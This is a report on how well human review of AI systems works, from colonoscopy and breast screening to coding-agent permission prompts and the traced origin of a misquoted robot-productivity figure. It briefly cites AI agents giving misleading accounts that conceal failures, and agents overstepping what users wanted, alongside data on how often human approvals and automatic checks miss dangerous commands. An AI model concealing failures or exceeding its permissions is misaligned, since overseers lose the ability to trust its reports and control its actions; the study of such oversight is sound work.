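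For decades the best-known evidence came from pilots and plant operators. Budzyń and colleagues provided some from medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

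If the AI caused that fall, skill can fade within months, even in doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload could explain the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI's help and become less attentive when it was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

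People who start out with AI may never build the skill. *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which software developers with AI help understood their code 17% less well than those without it. An insurer whose new assessors have only reviewed AI recommendations could face the same problem in a few years, when the people who learned to judge claims without AI retire.

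Skill affects both whether people can do without an agent and how they use one. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who explained their reasoning aloud while doing a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often split the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they finished less of the test. With only 20 participants, the study is more descriptive than quantitative, but it suggests that ranking assessors by files per hour would put the careful ones at the bottom.

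## Which ways of arranging the review work best?

The best-tested arrangement gives the riskiest cases more human attention, as a large Swedish breast-screening trial did. Changes to what a reviewer sees and when, such as hiding the AI's answer at first or showing its reasons, have had mixed results. Planting errors for reviewers to catch and limiting their caseloads are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

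### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they see or accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it. Others saw its suggestion and reasons immediately, sometimes with a note of its confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants either gave their own answer first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table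 shows how often participants found the right ingredient, as a percentage.

| | No AI | Suggestion and reasons at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people without AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. It raised accuracy by 19 points on those questions, which made up a quarter of the total, so overall accuracy should have risen by almost five points. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing apparently made people more sceptical in general, and only partly better at telling good advice from bad.

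The three forcing designs did about equally well. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Forcing most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, such people also benefit more from seeing an AI's reasons without its recommendation.

A later experiment suggests that results depend on which questions reviewers are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding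 to mental effort, and asking both kinds brought no further benefit. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose a design by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

A simple warning may work as well as one that also forces people to write an answer. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery to steer them, for example towards a costlier hotel with a lower rating. A warning just before the decision reduced the share who followed the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring a written answer as well had no detectable extra effect, but with five conditions the experiment could easily have missed a modest one, and the choices had no real consequences. The review *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias,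 and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention to frequent warnings.

Answering first is probably the most widely recommended forcing design, but its results are mixed. In the heart-sound study, physicians who answered first did worse than the others once the AI had failed completely. It is also slow, because the assessor has to work through each claim in full. But it records what the assessor would have decided alone, which the insurer can compare with the final decision and the correct answer. Doing this for 100 random claims a week would take about eight hours and would show whether the AI's advice helps or harms decisions.

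### Explanations and confidence displays

A fluent explanation makes people more likely to agree with an AI whether its answer is right or wrong, even though explanations are supposed to expose bad reasoning. Checking each explanation takes effort, so Buçinca and colleagues think people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, which a fluent explanation improves. *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

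Explanations can help if they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people. Over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn. The researchers suggest that some explanations in earlier studies had no effect because they didn't save people enough work in checking the answer.

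Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim for a stained ceiling. If its reason is that "the damage pattern is consistent with long-term neglect", the assessor has to study all the photographs again. If it cites a clause about known leaks and links to a plumber's invoice from March, the assessor can check within a minute whether the invoice mentions the leak. Checking the cited evidence works for mistakes in that evidence, but it won't reveal a letter the AI overlooked.

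Even an easy check helps only if people make it. In the meal experiment, the AI's errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could have compared the list with the picture, but few seem to have done so. Professionals have more at stake than these participants, who earned about $10 an hour, but bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study.

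Researchers have also tried partial explanations, which leave the user to supply some of the reasoning (de Jong and colleagues, 2025). Ghosh and colleagues report that such designs have reduced over-reliance, in some cases without a loss of accuracy. They warn that adding explanations to a long AI output may just give the reviewer more to read.

Showing the AI's confidence takes almost no effort, but it can only help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and many models aren't. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no detectable difference. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant average benefit from explanations or confidence displays.

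### Both sides, and evidence from elsewhere

The AI could instead give the best case for each option. After its coin-flip trial, Anthropic recommended showing both sides, although the trial didn't test this. The closest evidence is on contrastive explanations, which give the AI's reasons for choosing one option over a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues include these among the designs that have reduced over-reliance.

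Having the AI argue both sides seems most useful for choices without a right answer, such as how to value the ten-year-old carpet. It is riskier where the AI is usually right, because every file would include an argument for the wrong decision. On the 95% of files where the AI's own recommendation is correct, an assessor persuaded by that argument would add an error. The same AI would also write both arguments, and might leave the same fact out of each.

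To catch omissions, the reviewer needs evidence that didn't pass through the AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents can give misleading accounts of their own work, including reports that conceal failures. An assessor can't discover this from the agent's summary alone, but might by opening the original photographs or phoning the customer.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since the clinical history helped radiologists slightly and the AI's predictions didn't. The main drawback is the time it takes. At ten minutes a call, phoning all 200 customers whose claims the AI would refuse each week would take about 33 hours.

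### Two independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps if the two people don't miss the same errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, and two assessors whose mistakes are unrelated each catch 40% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its right answers.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
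| Two, either can overrule the AI | 32 | 18.9 | 36.9 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 17.6 | 0.3 | 32.7 |

Two assessors who can each overrule the AI catch many more errors than one assessor does, but they also add twice as many. Sending disagreements to a third assessor almost eliminates the added errors. This arrangement takes about 2,043 reviews instead of 1,000 and removes about seven more errors, so the extra reviews are worthwhile only if those errors are serious.

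The calculation is too optimistic if both assessors see the AI's answer, because both may anchor on it and miss the same errors. At least one should decide without seeing it. European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to do this because they have too few experienced radiologists.

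An AI can act as one of the independent readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored above a set risk level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. An insurer could similarly have an assessor decide each claim without seeing the AI's answer, and send a second assessor only the claims on which the first assessor and the AI disagree.

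### The MASAI trial

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), the Swedish trial behind the earlier evidence for routing, is the leading example of review arranged by risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. The trial had no exclusion criteria and only 172 of 106,106 women declined, so its participants closely resembled the women who normally attend screening. Their median age was about 54.

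*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reading scans. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

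Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were off by default, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of the reading. The trial combined three arrangements: routing by risk, a warning about the level of risk, and judging before seeing the AI's detailed findings. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would miss fewer cancers among high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms among low-risk ones. Seeing the scores might counteract the tendency to miss rare things.

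| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did far fewer readings for the AI group but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29% (interval 9% to 51%). They raised only seven more false alarms.

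They also often disagreed with the software. For the about 1% of scans with the highest risk, their instructions were to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Following the software every time would have led to many more false alarms.

The last row of the table comes from the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. It covers interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported reading didn't raise this rate by 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a 20% increase but doesn't establish a reduction. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the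 12% fall as nonsignificant.

Finding 76 more cancers had little effect on the number that appeared later. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early could still help. But MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the effect on both is unknown.

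The trial involved 16 radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that calls back relatively few women. It also can't separate the effects of its three arrangements. The increase in cancers found was 20% in an early analysis of about 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more, although chance could also explain the difference.

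Routing by risk still leaves some cancers with only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. An organisation that routes cases by an AI's score should therefore recheck its routing rule after each update.

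An insurer that copied MASAI would have one assessor review most claims and two review the riskiest tenth. The trial is good evidence for dropping the second reader on low-risk cases, but not for leaving those cases without any human reader.

### Planted errors and limits on caseload

An organisation can put wrong answers into the review queue on purpose and count how many its reviewers correct. Researchers already do this in experiments, as Bono did with false verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial.

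If the insurer plants 50 wrong recommendations in a week and its assessors correct 20, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 26% to 55%. After four weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must stop them before any letter goes out. Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To measure the false override rate, the insurer needs claims on which it knows the AI is right.

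Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the AI gets 1% of 2,000 claims wrong, adding 200 planted errors would raise the share of wrong answers in the queue to 10% and add about 17 hours of review. The experiments described here used planted errors to measure reviewers and did not test whether planting made them more attentive. Reviewers who expect planted errors might also overrule more right answers.

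Limiting the caseload addresses fatigue and lack of time, though the work cited here does not establish how many files a day is too many. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites evidence that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Gaube and colleagues treat the time available for review as part of the design of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through the job and training them to recognise signs of fatigue.

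At five minutes a file, a limit of 60 files a day gives each assessor five hours of review, and 2,000 claims a week would need about seven assessors. If the insurer has only four, it has to hire more people, make customers wait or send fewer claims to review. The limit should allow for the extra time an override takes, because otherwise the easiest way for assessors to meet the daily target is to approve everything.

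### The arrangements compared

The ratings below take into account the design of the studies and how closely they resemble real review work. Most of the studies provide little evidence about long-term use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they kept using it.

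| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Mixed: more errors caught in the 2021 experiment, worse results in the heart-sound study |
| Other cognitive forcing, such as a delay or questions about assumptions | Accepting answers without thinking | Mixed: some designs reduce over-reliance, others add little or may make it worse |
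| AI gives reasons | Not knowing what to check | Mixed: no average benefit, but more promising when the answer becomes cheap to check |
| AI shows its confidence | Giving doubtful and safe answers the same attention | Weak: no average benefit |
| AI argues both sides | Unnoticed steering where there is no right answer | Weak: indirect support from contrastive explanations |
| Evidence that bypasses the AI | Mistakes and omissions in the AI's account | Moderate: a small gain in one experiment with radiologists |
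| Two independent reviewers | Errors that one person misses | Moderate: good support in breast screening, less certain elsewhere |
| More readers for riskier cases | Spending scarce attention on safe cases | Strong in breast screening: one very large randomised trial |
| Planted errors | Unknown catch rate, and inattention when errors are rare | Strong as a measurement, indirect as a way to keep people alert |
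| Limit on caseload | Fatigue and lack of time | Indirect: vigilance falls under heavy caseloads, but the right limit is unknown |

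## Can human review keep up with AI agents?

At organisations that use AI agents heavily, the agents produce more than people can read, and users approve nearly all of the agents' requests for permission. People seem to do better when they review a plan or a finished piece of work than when they approve each step, though the evidence is indirect.

### From single answers to chains of actions

Suppose the insurer replaces its recommendation system with an agent that handles each claim from start to finish. The agent reads the customer's email, finds the policy, asks a plumber for a report, values the damage, updates the file and makes the payment. If it takes 30 actions per claim, 2,000 claims a week produce 60,000 actions. Reviewers who spent ten seconds approving each action would need about 167 hours a week, the same time as a five-minute check of every claim, but nobody would consider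 a claim as a whole.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each action has a 99.5% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the agent gets all 30 right on only 86% of claims. The mistake may also look harmless. If the agent opens last year's version of the policy at step four, every later step can be correct in itself and the customer still gets the wrong amount. The old system's recommendation gave the assessor an obvious decision to review, whereas a file lookup that nobody thinks of as a decision may determine the outcome of a claim the agent handles.

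To follow all this, an overseer would have to track the agent's plan, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives each tool and its exchanges with other agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some of this material changes or disappears during the run, and that a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer. Testing beforehand can't cover every case either, because agents are designed to work without anyone specifying their steps in advance.

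### How much there is to read

Anthropic has some of the best figures, because it has built its own work around agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

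Reading time varies widely by department. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post about the report, gives the weekly reading time per person as 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week and equals about 6.4 million words at the report's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute.

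Requiring a reviewer to read everything an agent writes is too strict, since a manager doesn't read every draft an employee throws away. But checking code or a contract takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute.

Waiting for human input also accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the 80% figure is a weak reason for people to approve things faster. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, which makes it hard to tell which requests to read first.

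### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

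| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Output roughly doubled, but only in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused. The company's changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

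The number of changes with no human review grew faster than the percentage did, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 after, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. Changes with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more reviewing but still falling behind.

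Developers reversed more changes than before, but output grew faster, so the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. This could mean that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that the human reviews the company lost had never caught much. It could also mean that developers haven't noticed the defects yet. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of how much useful software reaches customers.

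Reviewers did check AI-written code. After the order, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same authors, and drew about 9% more human comments. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so output might rise less at an ordinary firm.

Public code shows a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet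 operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Human reviewers now also use AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand code changes or guide their review. Interviews suggested that they did so because they had a growing volume of code to review. Using AI saves time, but a reviewer who relies on its account of a change may miss whatever the AI missed.

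### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

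Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

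Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automatic check. The testers had none of their own files at stake. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so tiredness may not explain the whole decline. Still, the catch rate was low even among people who had seen few requests. Developers protecting their own work would need a catch rate several times higher than the testers' to match the automatic check.

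Even such weak approval can be better than none under the review formula. Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands and needlessly refuse 3% of the safe ones. Their decisions are a net benefit if a dangerous command does at least 44 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is easy to believe when a refusal wastes a minute and the command deletes a database, though the calculation ignores the time people spend on the other 199 requests.

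The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan is readable, arrives before the work starts and concerns something the user cares about. But users may reject a plan just because they changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch a bad plan. And in Anthropic's coin-flip trial, many analysts gave up their own plans when the agent objected.

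### How experienced developers oversee agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers had trouble recruiting elsewhere because developers at other firms were wary of discussing confidential work.

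The developers described four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent has done anything, but most oversight research is about how people check finished output. At the insurer, the equivalent would be to set a payment limit and agree with the agent on how to handle an unusual claim before it starts work.

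Reviewing the finished code was hard, and the developers took shortcuts. Some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, who discuss the same study, developers also treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Both shortcuts are sensible when nobody has time to read all the code. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Reading the plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

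The study relied on interviews, and people may be less careful on a busy afternoon than they say they are. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to have more trouble. That seems likely, but the study had no such group for comparison.

### What should replace step-by-step approval?

Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign agents around the person who oversees them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They ask developers to build in pauses at important points and screens that help people regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also worry that developers will train new agents on users' approvals. The agents would then learn from careless approvals that bad actions are acceptable.

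The decline from 17% to 5% fits their account of attention. Their claim about skill has less support, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, and studies such as the Polish one on colonoscopy can't separate lost skill from other causes. The developer study supports their case, but it isn't entirely independent, because Passi is an author of both papers. It is also unclear how well the remedy would work, because experiments with designs that force people to think have had mixed results, and an engineer can't read 424 hours of output in a week with any interface.

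Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, is more pessimistic about repeated approval. In June 2026, Brandwine told The Register, a technology news site, that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine compared them to nurses who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after weeks of false alarms.

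Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about decline, although the catch rate was low to begin with, at 17%. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest here, because customers can run far more agents on its cloud service if nobody has to approve each action.

Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* explains that each agent has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is accountable for any damage. Amazon also uses fixed bans on destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions to its task. These bans and limits can prevent harm, but accountability alone works only by making people more careful beforehand. It could also make an employee one of Elish's moral crumple zones if someone else chose the agent and its permissions.

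Amazon has also added human review. The Wharton School's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company introduced reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. The added reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because reviewing a whole change is a different job from approving hundreds of commands.

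A third approach is to let an automatic check handle routine steps and have people review only the rare, costly or irreversible ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding an ordinary user's approval to the check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

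The check did worse on real cases. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the company's agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions at the time, so attentive people do catch some oversteps. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

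This approach has the best evidence of the three, at least for coding, though most of that evidence comes from one vendor. The approach also depends on someone correctly judging which steps are serious. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

The insurer could let its agent look things up and update files freely, but require an assessor to approve refusals and large payments. If there were 250 such claims a week and each took five minutes, review would take about 21 hours a week. But if the agent opened the wrong version of the policy at step four, its summary will probably still look consistent, so the assessor has to open the customer's policy before approving a refusal.

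## Are people and robots faster and more accurate together?

A robot that times its work to suit a person can greatly reduce how long the person waits. But there is little good evidence that the two together finish a job sooner than the faster of them would alone. There is even less evidence on accuracy, because most experiments timed the work and didn't count mistakes.

In a laboratory experiment with toy building blocks, the time people spent waiting for a robot fell by 85%. This is probably the source of the claim, which managers often hear, that human-robot teams at BMW are 85% more productive than either people or robots working alone.

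### How Chaski picks a robot's next action

Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, tested software that lets a robot carry out a shared plan with a person. They took their ideas from research on military, aviation and medical teams. In the best teams, people decide who does what as they go along, tell each other when they start and finish a task, and try not to keep anyone waiting.

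Chaski needs a plan before work starts. The plan lists the activities, the order they have to go in, the deadlines, who can do each activity and how long each of them takes. Each duration is a range. If an activity starts at time X₁ and ends at time X₂, the plan contains a condition of the form

a ≤ X₂ − X₁ ≤ b

In the experiment, a was 15 seconds and b was 30 seconds when the person fetched a bag of blocks, and they were 65 and 120 seconds when the robot did.

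People don't stick to schedules, and working out a new one after every surprise can take a computer tens of seconds or more. Chaski therefore does most of the calculation in advance, by building a compact record of the workable schedules for every way of dividing up the tasks. Once work begins, the person and the robot each announce when they start and finish a task. Chaski rules out any next action that would make a deadline impossible to meet, and favours the remaining actions with the shortest unavoidable wait for the person. It responded within 250 milliseconds, about as fast as a person reacts, on 89% of test plans, compared with 24% for an earlier method.

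Suppose the person will finish the current piece in 15 to 50 seconds and will then need the red squares, which only the robot is allowed to fetch. If the robot gets the red squares first, they arrive after 65 seconds at the earliest, so the person waits at least 15 seconds. If the robot gets the blue squares first, the red ones arrive after 130 seconds at the earliest, and the person waits at least 80 seconds. Chaski would send the robot for the red squares first.

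Chaski's anticipation is modest because it relies entirely on the announcements and doesn't interpret what a person is trying to do. The 2011 version also couldn't make a new plan if someone changed their mind halfway through an activity, so the experiment's rules didn't allow such changes.

### What the experiment found

Sixteen people from the Boston area each worked with Nexi, a wheeled robot about 1.2 metres tall with two arms, to build three structures as fast as possible. The person did all the building. Either could fetch the six bags of blocks, but the person could fetch at most one bag between structures, so the robot had to fetch at least three.

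The researchers randomly assigned eight people to work with a robot that Chaski controlled, while the other eight told the robot which bag to bring each time. Every team did the task twice. Two analysts used video to measure idle time, the time a participant spent watching the robot without handling any blocks.

| Average | Robot chooses its own actions | Person commands each step |
|---|---|---|
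| Idle time, first attempt | 5 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Idle time, second attempt | 8 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Time to finish, first attempt | 13.6 minutes | 15.4 minutes |
| Time to finish, second attempt | 11.2 minutes | 12.1 minutes |

Average idle time fell 85%, from 44 seconds to 6, which is unlikely to be chance. Teams with Chaski also finished 7% to 12% faster, but this difference was not statistically significant. With groups of eight and such varied times, the first-attempt results are compatible with anything from Chaski saving about five minutes to adding about a minute and a half.

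People who gave commands were also idle for only 44 seconds in a task of about 14 minutes, so a robot that never kept them waiting would have saved about 5% of the time. If Chaski had made the teams 85% more productive, their first attempt would have taken 8.3 minutes instead of 15.4.

No person or robot worked alone in the experiment, so it can't show that a team does better than either partner would. The robot couldn't have built the structures by itself, but a person could have, and might have been just as fast. Shah and colleagues gave Chaski a range of times for each activity, based on a pilot study. For one person doing all the building and fetching all six bags, those ranges add up to between 6.6 and 14.5 minutes. The teams with Chaski averaged 11.2 to 13.6 minutes. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the robot was useful mainly because the rules stopped people from fetching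 their own blocks. Those rules were reasonable for studying teamwork, since a factory might want to spare its workers heavy lifting or long walks, but they make the experiment a poor guide to whether a robot speeds up a job.

Participants also rated 17 statements about the robot and the team. Those who worked with Chaski agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other 16 statements, including whether the team worked fluently together. With 17 statements tested, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

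### How idle time became productivity

The paper doesn't mention BMW. The experiment took place in a laboratory, and its funders included the US Navy's research office and Boeing.

Will Knight's 2014 article in MIT Technology Review, *How Human-Robot Teamwork Will Upend Manufacturing*, mentions both BMW and the 85% figure. Knight described the robots in BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and explained that BMW was developing its next generation of robots with Shah's laboratory at MIT. He later wrote that Shah had shown that efficient human-robot teams can be more productive than people or robots alone. In the next sentence, he gave the 85% reduction in idle time, without linking that figure to productivity or to BMW.

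Four years later, the pieces had been combined in *Human + Machine*, a business book by two executives at the consulting firm Accenture (Daugherty and Wilson, 2018). They described a study with BMW and wrote that human-robot interactions in the car plant were about 85% more productive than either humans or robots on their own. Their endnote cites Knight's article.

The claim then spread without the endnote. Intelligent CIO Europe, a trade magazine, attributed it to researchers at MIT. *How a human-robot workforce can increase efficiency* (Newcomb, 2021) reported that Wilson repeated the figure at a conference in November 2021. This time Wilson left out the comparison with people or robots alone, and said the growing demand for customised cars was a significant part of the reason for the gain.

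The book's endnote cites the 2014 article, but some of the other links are inferences. One is that the article's 85% comes from the Chaski experiment. Knight didn't name a paper, but the researcher, the measure and the number all match. The others are that the book's writers ran two neighbouring sentences together and that the trade magazine took its version from the book. There may be an unpublished BMW study that found an 85% gain, but the book doesn't cite one.

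BMW did pay for a related study, *Comparative performance of human and mobile robotic assistants in collaborative fetch-and-deliver tasks* (Unhelkar, Siu and Shah, 2014). It compared a robot assistant with a human one at bringing tools and materials from carts to workers on a car assembly line. The study did not test whether a mixed team outproduces people or robots alone, so it can't be the basis of the BMW claim either.

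### Learning each other's jobs

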